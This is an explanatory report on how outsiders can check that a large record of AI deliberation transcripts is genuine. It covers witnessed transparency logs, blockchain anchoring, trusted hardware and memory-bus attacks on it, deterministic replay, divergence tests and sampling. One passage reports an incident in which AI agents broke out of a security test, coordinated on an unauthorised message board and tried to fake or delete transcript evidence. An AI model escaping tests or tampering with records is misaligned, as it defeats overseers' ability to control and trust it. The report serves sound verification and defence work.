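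Witnesses have to be independent as well as numerous. Eight witnesses that rent servers from one cloud company, or that one government can compel to sign, may offer no more protection than one. The log's operator should not choose the witnesses. Each witness also needs to keep a reliable record of the last root it signed, because an honest witness that loses this record and restores an old backup could sign the wrong history by mistake.

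A witness needs only a root and a consistency proof, which together take up less than a kilobyte even for the million-transcript log, so a library could afford to do the job. Because the witness doesn't need to see the transcripts, its cosignature is no evidence that they are genuine. A single cosignature also reveals little about the log's past because, as Niels notes, it could be the first that the witness has ever given to that log. Two cosignatures from the same witness mean that everything in the smaller tree is still in the larger one.

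### Anchoring roots in a blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend, following rules that keep them in agreement on a single order of entries. The operator can anchor its log by putting the log's root in a blockchain transaction. The auditor and the public can then look up the same entry, which will match at most one of R and R*. They have to trust the blockchain's participants not to rewrite old entries, and they need an accurate copy of the ledger.

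The auditor and the public also have to know which entry to look up. If the operator anchored R from one account and R* from another, and gave them different account numbers, both would find a matching root. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) have the operator publish its account and contract addresses elsewhere. If the same account later anchors a conflicting root for the same batch, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. They argue that, of the methods they compared, only anchoring doesn't require the disputing parties to agree beforehand on whose infrastructure to trust. That is an advantage, but the parties still have to agree on a blockchain and an account. An operator could include the account number when it announces the deliberation, before it runs any sessions.

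Bindschaedler and colleagues built a recorder that links the actions of AI agents in a hash chain, groups them in batches of 100 under a Merkle tree, and anchors a value for each batch. They tested it mainly on simulated work of up to 10,000 actions:

| | Plain log | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per action | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
| Storage per action | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |
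| Forks detected | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Preparing and signing an anchor took roughly 30 milliseconds per batch. At these speeds, the recorder could handle 1,048,576 transcripts in under ten minutes. The researchers measured the computation used by 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and projected from this a cost for 100,000 actions of $2.30 on a cheap network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At the fees they assumed, an operator that anchored one root an hour from 1 March to 30 April would pay about $3.40 on the cheap network or $10,000 on Ethereum, either of which is a small sum for an organisation that can afford to run a million AI sessions.

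In the fork test, the researchers anchored one version of a log, recorded a different version separately, and compared it with the anchors. Every fork was bound to be detected, because a changed log has a different root. The result shows that the software works, but not that it would catch an operator who anchored two histories from two accounts. The paper also assumes an attacker who takes over an honest machine, rather than an operator who is dishonest from the start. The recorder deliberately logs only the actions the model proposes, not its reasoning. An operator would have to change the recorder to use it for a deliberation, where the reasoning is the main thing the public needs to see.

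*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) gives a practical reason for keeping evidence outside the operator's machines. It cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research into an incident that year in which OpenAI's models broke out of an internal security test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and the investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence. Anchoring would have made it harder to rewrite anything already in the log. But as Brömme acknowledges, whoever controls the recording software can suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The paper describes a design but doesn't measure its speed or security.

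A log can use both witnesses and blockchain anchoring. Witnesses can check that entries have only been added to the log before anyone relies on its latest root. A blockchain records the root without checking it against the previous one, but many unrelated parties keep copies of it, even if the operator and all its witnesses have closed down.

### Standards for logging AI records

In June 2026 the IETF published a general design for transparency logs, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against a published policy, adds it to a log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. The document is a Proposed Standard, the first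 level of the IETF's standards track, but its companion specification for the software interface, *SCITT Reference APIs* (2026), was still a draft in May.

SCITT was written for software supply chains, but a service can log any kind of signed statement, so an AI operator could register the hash of each transcript. The standard requires that everyone with access to the log see the same entries in the same order, but leaves the method to the log's designer. A receipt must include an inclusion proof, while consistency proofs are optional. An operator could therefore truthfully advertise "SCITT receipts" for its transcripts without any outside witness, so a verifier should ask who else signs the roots.

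Birkholz and colleagues allow a service whose signing key has been compromised to roll its log back to an earlier point and continue with a new key. An honest service may need to do this, but a dishonest operator could falsely claim its key was stolen in order to remove embarrassing transcripts. If witnesses had signed the later roots, the operator would at least have to explain the rollback in public. Registering each transcript with several services, as the standard permits, would also leave copies of the evidence outside the operator's control.

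*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) is a proposal specifically for AI that builds on SCITT and sets out requirements for records of automated decisions. It is an individual submission to the IETF, which anyone can make, and has no formal standing there. Kamimura belongs to the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which has an interest in seeing such records adopted. The draft identifies the right threat, a log keeper that rebuilds the entire log with altered content, and recommends that designers consider requiring regular anchoring with outside parties. It also claims that Merkle proofs can show that no records are missing, but they can't reveal a session that the operator never logged.

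### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and that the logs help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't mention tamper evidence, hashes, signatures or outside witnesses, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it prescribes no cryptographic protection. Kamimura wrongly lists "tamper-evident storage preventing log manipulation" among its requirements. Kamimura also attributes the six-month minimum for keeping logs to Article 12, but it comes from Articles 19 and 26.

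Kamimura gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the logging rules become enforceable. That was the date for most high-risk systems in the Act as passed in 2024, with 2 August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An operator should take the date from the Act's current consolidated text, not from Kamimura's draft.

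The Act may not cover the deliberation. Its high-risk category consists of listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products. A model that debates whether AI systems should have legal rights doesn't clearly belong to either group. Even if it did, an operator could satisfy Article 12 with an ordinary, editable log file. The public would have to demand outside witnesses or persuade lawmakers to require them.

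## Trusted hardware: having the machine sign what it ran

Witnesses can confirm that everyone sees the same version of transcript 40,000, but not that the named model wrote it. Attestation is meant to provide evidence of that. A chip in the operator's server signs a statement about which software the server is running, using a key that the operator shouldn't be able to extract.

The case for attestation is largely practical. It works with very large models and lets them run at nearly normal speed. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can stay secret, so a company could show that a transcript came from its best closed model without releasing the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* puts the slowdown from cryptographic proofs at several orders of magnitude, although newer proof systems have narrowed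 the gap. The paper also notes that developers no longer have to write special software. Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent rent out confidential virtual machines, which run ordinary programs but are designed to keep the machine's owner from looking inside.

A protected area like this is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it.

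### From start-up to signed transcript

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how a server can attest to its software. An operator could extend the method to transcript 40,000 as follows:

1. The server starts. It hashes each piece of software before running it, and a security chip adds each hash to a running value, much as a hash chain adds transcripts. The final value is called the measurement.
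2. The program that runs the model creates a new pair of keys inside the enclave. The private key never leaves.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the new public key. It signs with its own secret key, and the manufacturer has issued a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The model writes transcript 40,000. The program hashes the transcript and signs the hash with the private key from step 2.
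5. A verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the chip's signature and the program's signature, then looks for the measurement on a published list of approved software.

The chip needs to sign only one statement each time the server starts. The program's signatures, at 64 bytes each, would add about 67 megabytes to the 42-gigabyte record.

The measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does. To learn that, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the file on the server was built from it. The most convincing way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file. Without one, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that experts use analysis tools to compare the file with the source, which takes more skill and leaves more room for error.

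The program also has to sign more than the transcript. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that can run many different models, so a verifier could not tell from the loader's measurement alone which model ran. For a deliberation, the loader should hash the weights as it loads them, then sign that hash together with the transcript, the seed and the complete input, including any hidden instructions. An operator that told the model to favor legal rights would then have to publish the instruction or fail the check.

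A hash of the weights shows that the same model wrote every transcript, but not that it is the model the operator named. If the developer sells public access to the named model, that service could attest to the same hash. Readers would then know that the deliberation used the public model, not a version with extra training.

### What confidential GPUs add

Most of a large language model's computation runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which are separate from the server's main processor. An enclave that covers only the main processor would leave out the most important part of the computation.

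Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two solutions. The first uses a GPU with a protected mode, available on some models beginning with Nvidia's H100. The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it internally, turns off debugging features and signs its own attestation. The second attaches an ordinary GPU to an enclave on the main processor, but data travels between them unencrypted, and they warn that this arrangement "is not airtight". They don't cover the links between GPUs, which an operator of the largest models would also need to protect because those models run on many GPUs at once.

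The protection slows models only slightly. Engineers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, benchmarked language models on H100s in 2024. The protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7 percent and had almost no effect on larger models working with long texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. At 7 percent, a deliberation that would have run from 1 March to 30 April would finish about four days late.

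### Apple's public log of software

Apple, Google and Anthropic have all published designs that use attestation for AI. They want to assure users that nobody at the company can read their private data, whereas the people running a deliberation need to assure the public about where a text came from. The technology is much the same, so what outsiders can check in these systems is a good guide to what they could check in a deliberation.

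Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, announced in 2024, that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple puts the measurement (a hash) of every software release in a public append-only log. The user's device encrypts its request so that only servers with a logged measurement can read it. The servers have no remote shell, which staff would normally use to log in and change things. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, so outsiders may know a release's hash for some time before they can inspect the software.

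The tools in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* let anyone with a suitable Mac verify that the log is consistent, download a release and run it in a simulated server. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who shows they can run unattested code from a privileged position on the network, and up to $1 million for the most serious remote attack.

However, Apple has published source code for only some components. flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the published source matches what the servers run. Researchers can still study the released files, but this is slower. Deliberation records face another limitation, because the user's device checks the attestation when it sends a request. People who read a transcript years later could check it only if the operator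 had saved and published the signed statements.

### Google's internal gatekeeper

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and handles the traffic in enclaves on AMD processors. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the service, and ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. Their report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), is unusually clear about who has to trust whom.

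A central Google system called Borg Prime, rather than the user's phone, checks the chip's statement. Borg Prime then gives the server a token, which the server needs to decrypt the phone's request. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this protects users well against a rogue employee. But Google as a whole could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server, and the phone would accept it.

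Google publishes hashes of the service's programs in a ledger, but at the time of NCC Group's review, auditors needed access to Google's internal systems. Anderson and colleagues write that only Google and the auditors it admits could verify whether someone had compromised the system. In November 2025 Google said that later releases would let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. If Google ran a deliberation on the system NCC Group reviewed, the public would have to trust Google and the auditors it had chosen.

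### Anthropic's sketch

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published with the white paper in June 2025, describes a system Anthropic was still researching. The weights stay encrypted until a small trusted loader needs them. A separate keyserver releases the decryption key only if the loader's machine presents the right measurement. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them.

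Anthropic calls this "just a sketch", so outsiders had a design to criticise but no running system to check. Anthropic was exploring keyservers run by other parties, who would validate the trusted code themselves, and this idea would suit a deliberation well. A university could run a keyserver and release the key only to a loader that its own staff had examined. The operator then couldn't quietly switch to a different loader. It could still run an unencrypted copy of the weights on another machine, but that machine couldn't produce valid attestations for the results.

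### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

All of this assumes that nobody can extract the chip's secret key. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that undermine this assumption when an attacker has physical access to the server. Each uses a small device fitted to the server's memory.

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works on DDR5, which current servers use, and SecurityWeek reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. It then ran GPU work outside any protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation, because the GPU's attestation relies on the enclave in the main processor. With this attack, a dishonest operator could produce transcripts with any model it liked, or have staff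 write them, and attach signatures that pass every check.

The chip makers do not plan to fix the problem. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel took the same position, according to The Hacker News (2025), and noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* quotes an Nvidia white paper on the H100 that excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". Excluding these attacks is reasonable for most of their customers, who rent machines in guarded buildings and worry mainly about remote intruders, but it is a serious problem here because the party under suspicion owns the building and can reach the hardware.

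The Hacker News also reports no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is not very reassuring, since if an operator attacked its own server, there would be no victim to notice the attack.

Forgery also requires fewer compromised machines than spying does. Apple spreads users' requests across many servers, so an attacker who breaks into one can read only a small share of them. But an operator with the key from a single chip could sign all 1,048,576 transcripts. A verifier might become suspicious if one server seemed to have written more text than it could in two months, but the operator could avoid this by extracting keys from a few more chips.

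Some attacks don't require physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's main enclave technology using only software. In January 2026 researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that lets someone who controls a server interfere with programs inside its enclaves. Chip makers can usually patch such flaws, and attestation statements include version numbers, so verifiers should reject statements from unpatched machines. A patch does not help with transcripts that the operator signed before anyone reported the flaw.

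### Taking the machine out of the operator's hands

The best response to physical attacks is to have someone other than the operator hold the machines. In June 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of Apple's AI service would run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centers. Apple controls the software and Google holds the machines, so neither has quite the power of an operator that controls both. A deliberation's operator that rented attested machines from an unrelated cloud company would need help from that company, or from a corrupt employee there, to carry out a physical attack.

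Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to slip in a doctored server. For the components that could do the most harm to users' privacy, it requires attestation that rests on at least two manufacturers' keys. A forger would have to defeat both, provided they are independent. TEE.fail shows that they may not be, since breaking an Intel processor was enough to defeat the attestation of an Nvidia GPU.

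Apple photographs the components of each server for its own data centers at high resolution before sealing the server with a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the later checks. An operator could hire several observers, including critics of the deliberation, and let them seal the machines before the first session. Someone would have to watch the seals until the last session, because an attacker needs access to only one server to obtain a usable key.

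### Whose keys the public has to trust

Even if the seals were perfect, a verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer. The verifier accepts the chip's signature because Intel, AMD, Nvidia or another company has certified the chip's key with its own root key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the theft of such keys among the risks, since a thief could forge attestations that look exactly like real ones. The company itself could do the same, or a government could order it to certify a chip that does not exist.

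Checking often depends on the manufacturers as well. When the security firm CENSUS examined a confidential H100 machine on Google Cloud, it used Intel's attestation service for the main processor and Nvidia's for the GPU.

Many people would accept this. Intel would risk its reputation by helping to rig a debate about legal rights for AI systems, and few operators could persuade it to try. But Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Apple and Google are all American companies. If an American operator published a deliberation on how countries should share power over AI, the Chinese government would have good reason to doubt evidence that depends on keys held by companies subject to American law. Americans would have the same doubts about a record attested only by Chinese chips.

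Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider how rival states could check each other's AI computations under a treaty. They propose installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and setting up a separate data center that the states verify together. They judge that rules about data center computations are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. A deliberation meant to persuade rival states could run in such a center, with each government's engineers inspecting the chips and the code. Citizens would depend less on a manufacturer's certificate and more on their own government's inspectors, though some would trust those inspectors less than they trust a manufacturer such as Intel.

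## Re-running the model: checking entries by recomputation

Attestation requires the public to rely on keys that a chip manufacturer certifies. A verifier can avoid this by running the model named in the record again on the recorded inputs and checking whether it produces the recorded text. This method, called replay, requires the model's weights, the complete inputs and the seed, which is the number that fixes the model's random choices of words.

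A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a score at each step. In many systems, the software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total, so likelier tokens are picked more often. A formula generates the noise from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed can recreate the noise. In principle, the same weights, inputs and seed should always produce the same transcript, word for word.

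A transcript that passes this check is what the named model produces from those inputs, no matter who ran it. Extracting the key from every chip in its data center would not help the operator forge one. Replay also needs no new cryptography and costs little. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. At $3, a verifier could replay transcript 40,000 for three cents and the whole record for about $31,000. Checking can cost even less than generating, because the checker already has the text and the model can process all its tokens at once. *DiFR* cites a speed-up of three to five times, and *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of up to 100 times.

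There are two main obstacles. Honest reruns can produce different text, and many companies keep their models' weights secret.

### Why honest reruns can differ

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but a large model performs billions of additions for each token.

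*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the main reason a re-run can produce different text is that servers handle requests together in batches of varying size. The server's software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. The text of transcript 40,000 can therefore depend on how many other sessions the operator was running at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer every time.

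To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the random noise turned off. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect the output, and that tiny early differences can grow into different chains of thought. In a transcript of 10,000 tokens, an early difference could change nearly everything after it. A verifier who only compared the recorded text with the recomputed text might therefore accuse an honest operator of fraud. Dishonest operators could also blame rounding for every mismatch.

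### Making the model repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab solved this by fixing the order of the additions. A kernel is a small program that performs one of the model's basic operations on a GPU. A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives exactly the same result for a request no matter how many other requests share the batch. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. However, a test job on a smaller model ran more slowly, taking 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one, compared with 26 with the usual kernels.

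Other developers adopted the idea. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a production model that uses batch-invariant kernels throughout with little loss of speed, although its developers wanted them mainly for training and debugging.

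Other tests found larger losses. In one from *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of its whole batch by 56 percent, and *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 percent. More recently, Xin, Feng and colleagues observed in *Detent* (2026) that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that output varies because software switches between kernels as the batch changes. They fixed the choice of kernels in advance and produced repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. At 1.17 times, a deliberation that would have run from 1 March to 30 April would finish about ten days late. An operator that wants the public to accept its conclusion could easily tolerate that delay.

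However, a label such as "deterministic mode" does not guarantee identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two such modes, each with two sets of kernels, by comparing the models' raw scores bit for bit. On a Llama model, three of the four combinations passed every test. On a Gemma model, all four failed some tests in every category. One category, especially important for replay, tested whether a model gives the same scores when it writes a text as when it later reads that text in a single pass, as a fast checker would. The combination that failed on Llama matched in only 3 of 384 such cases. Slightly different scores usually lead to the same token, so the texts would have differed less often than the scores.

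Qin and colleagues then built their own engine, Vosti, and used software to check a proof that its scheduling and caching can't affect the scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It was slower than both programs' normal modes, but faster than one of the two deterministic modes.

These guarantees apply to one combination of model, software and hardware, so a verifier may need the same type of GPU as the operator. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents kernels that give identical results on different types of GPU. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model took about twice as long to run with these kernels. They work on only one GPU at a time, which rules out the largest models.

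If the operator can make runs exactly repeatable, the verifier only has to check whether the texts match. Otherwise, the verifier has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

### Token-DiFR: allowing for rounding

Karvonen and colleagues developed a test called Token-DiFR, short for Token-Divergence-From-Reference. It compares each recorded token with the one that a trusted copy of the model would have picked using the same seed:

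1. The verifier gives the trusted copy the inputs and the recorded transcript. At each position, the copy scores the possible next tokens, given the recorded words up to that point.
2. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the token with the highest total.
3. The verifier subtracts the recorded token's total from the highest total. The result is zero if the two tokens are the same, and the verifier caps very large values.
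4. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose that the trusted copy considers three tokens at one position in transcript 40,000:

| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rights" | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| "duties" | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| "status" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |

The copy would pick "duties". If the recorded word is "duties", the difference is zero. If it is "rights", the difference is 0.2, which rounding might explain. If it is "status", the difference is 2.3, which is much more suspicious. Honest runs occasionally produce large differences too, so the test relies on averages. Because the copy continues from the recorded words, one early mismatch doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

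Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with between eight and 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest. They then ran the models with various faults, including weights compressed to four bits each, a common way to cut costs. They report accuracy as AUC, the chance that the test gives a randomly chosen faulty batch a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect test would score 1. For four-bit compression, Token-DiFR's AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, a small part of one transcript.

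The test also detected the wrong seed almost perfectly within 300 tokens. This is encouraging because text written by the right model with the wrong seed is much closer to the genuine output than anything the operator's staff might write. The test was worse at detecting a small change in temperature, a setting that controls how random the word choices are. When the honest runs came from several hardware setups, the AUC for one model was only 0.77 even after 10,000 tokens. The test worked well when the verifier and provider used the same setup.

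The faults did not include a model given a little extra training to favor legal rights, which might be a dishonest operator's most tempting substitute. Such a model would probably be about as easy to detect as a compressed one if the training changed its scores as much, but somebody should test this.

An average can also hide a short edit. If staff rewrote one 20-token sentence, they would change only 0.2 percent of the transcript. In the closest experiment, a deliberate bug affected 1 percent of tokens, and the ordinary average missed a mild form of the bug on one model. A version of the test that counted only the largest differences detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. Verifiers should use both versions and look for several large differences in a row.

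Any tolerance also gives the operator some freedom to choose the output. If rounding could explain either of two tokens at 1 percent of positions, transcript 40,000 would have about 100 places where the operator could choose. Each choice leads to a different continuation, so the operator could try many versions and keep one that favors legal rights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied the same freedom as a way for thieves to hide stolen weights in a model's answers. Their test cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent. That would slow down a thief who needs to move a terabyte, but an operator choosing among a few endings needs far less information, so exact replay is worth the extra computing time for a deliberation.

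Even exact replay can't stop an operator from trying thousands of seeds and logging only the transcripts it likes best. To prevent this, someone else has to assign the seeds, for example with a public randomness beacon. Replay also can't find a session that the operator left out of the log, unless an outside party independently recorded the machines' traffic.

### What each entry has to contain

Replay can fail because the operator left a detail out of the entry. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues audited five commercial services that offered the same Llama model. Two scored poorly at least partly because they used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which was not necessarily dishonest. Besides the seed and the hash of the weights, an entry should therefore include the exact text the model received, the temperature and other sampling settings, the numerical precision,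 and the software and hardware versions. If the operator logs all this before anyone checks the entry, it can't later invent an unusual configuration to explain a mismatch.

Some sessions might also use a search engine or another outside tool. The web may have changed, so a verifier has to replay the session with the recorded search results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that this tests whether the output is consistent with the recorded results, but not whether the outside event happened. An operator could invent a court ruling that gave an AI system legal rights and record it as a search result, and the session would still pass replay. Readers would have to check for themselves whether the ruling exists.

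### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The operator can also publish fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The largest values are the least sensitive to rounding. A verifier later runs the text through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether its activations are close enough to the recorded ones. For the million-transcript record, the fingerprints would take up about 85 gigabytes, twice as much as the text.

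In Ong and colleagues' tests, the method distinguished four models without error and gave no false alarms when the verifier used a different type of GPU. It also detected every secret change they made to the instructions. One hidden instruction was to always praise tacos, and an instruction to favor legal rights would work in much the same way. Karvonen and colleagues' fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected four-bit compression from only two tokens with an AUC above 0.999.

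But a fingerprint shows only that somebody ran the text through the model, not that the model chose the words. The operator's staff could write transcript 40,000 by hand, run it through the named model and publish the genuine activations. Karvonen and colleagues say this kind of check proves "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a provider that uses a cheaper model to choose the tokens and the full model only to compute the fingerprints.

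Fingerprints work better against a company that wants to save money than against an operator that wants a particular conclusion. To fake them, the company would have to run the expensive model anyway, which removes much of the benefit of cheating. The operator would gladly pay to run it. Fingerprints are therefore a useful addition to checking a deliberation's tokens, but a poor substitute for it.

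### Settling a dispute with one small calculation

Suppose a university replays transcript 40,000 and reports that everything from token 3,001 onward is wrong. The operator replies that the university made a mistake. Most readers can't run the model, so they need another way to decide whom to believe.

Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, uses a technique called refereed delegation. If two parties start from the same point and reach different results, there must be a first step at which they part. A referee finds that step and repeats only that step:

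1. Both parties send the referee hashes of their work after every 100 tokens. The hashes agree at token 3,000 and differ at token 3,100.
2. Both send a hash for each token in between. The first difference is at token 3,001.
3. For that token, both send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model. At operation 412, the inputs agree and the outputs differ.
4. The referee obtains the inputs to operation 412, performs it and sees whose output is correct.

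If the parties disagree about the inputs instead, they have to show where each input came from. A Merkle proof can show that a disputed weight belongs to the model the operator committed to.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power required to run the model. The largest single operation in most such models can be split into pieces that each need only dozens of megabytes of memory. A newspaper that could never run the model itself could therefore act as referee with an ordinary computer, and its rivals could repeat the calculation.

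The referee reaches the correct answer as long as at least one of the parties is honest. If the university were secretly working with the operator, it would not dispute a false entry, so several institutions that distrust the operator should do the replaying. The method also needs exactly repeatable arithmetic, because otherwise rounding differences could make two honest parties disagree. The operator also has to answer the referee's questions, so the rules should specify in advance that an operator that refuses loses the dispute.

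### How many transcripts to check

A university might not want to replay all 1,048,576 transcripts, especially if the model is expensive to run. Suppose it checks *k* transcripts chosen at random, and let *f* be the share of all transcripts that the operator forged. Each check misses the forgeries with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, all *k* miss with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one forgery is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

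| Share forged | Forged transcripts in the record | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,486 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,049 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 105 | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed depends almost entirely on the share of the record that is forged, not on the record's size. A record a thousand times longer would still need about 2,995 checks if 0.1 percent of it were forged. At $3 per million tokens, those checks would cost about $90.

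A small sample is therefore good evidence against widespread forgery but very poor evidence against a single forgery. If the operator forged only transcript 40,000, a random sample of 2,995 different transcripts would have about a 1 in 350 chance of including it. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, the university would have to check 95 percent of the record. One forged transcript might change the conclusion, for example if it summarised thousands of earlier sessions for the final debate.

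Verifiers should therefore replay every transcript that the conclusion relies on heavily, and sample the rest. Anyone who quotes a transcript could replay it first for a few cents. If the weights are published and the model is this cheap to run, a group of newspapers could pay to replay the whole record. A full replay becomes harder to afford if the model costs far more to run or the deliberation fills billions of transcripts.

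The formula assumes that checking a forged transcript always reveals the forgery. If checks catch only 90 percent of the forgeries they examine, the university needs 3,328 checks instead of 2,995. False alarms are a bigger problem. Karvonen and colleagues focused on their test's performance when it wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of honest batches. If each transcript counted as one batch, that rate would produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 2,995 and more than 10,000 in the whole record. A forged transcript could easily go unnoticed among them. Verifiers would need a stricter threshold, or a second, more exact test for every flagged transcript.

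As in the audit of 25 transcripts, the public beacon should pick the sample, but only after the operator has logged every transcript with its inputs and seed and the witnesses have signed the root. A single pulse is too short to pick 2,995 transcripts directly, but anyone can hash it with each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, use 20 bits of each hash to select a transcript, and get the same list as everyone else. As Ong and colleagues note, a provider that doesn't know which outputs someone will check has a reason to be honest about all of them.

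### When the weights are secret

All of this requires the model's weights, which an operator that uses a closed model may refuse to publish. Outsiders can still test the model if its developer sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions and receive answers.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test of whether two sources run the same model. The tester collects about ten answers from each source to each of about 25 prompts, and counts how often pairs of answers have the same token in the same position. If answers from different sources match less often than answers from the same source, the sources probably run different models. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and repeat the count each time.

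Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. It detected compressed or watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 percent, though it did much worse with the mildest form of compression. It detected extra training more than half the time after a single pass through just 1,000 examples. In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial Llama services, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

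A verifier could use this test to compare the record with the developer's API. The test needs several answers to each prompt, so it would suit sessions that the operator ran repeatedly from the same inputs. Its great advantage is that the operator doesn't have to cooperate. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of AI services and found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt on their own to guard against the provider.

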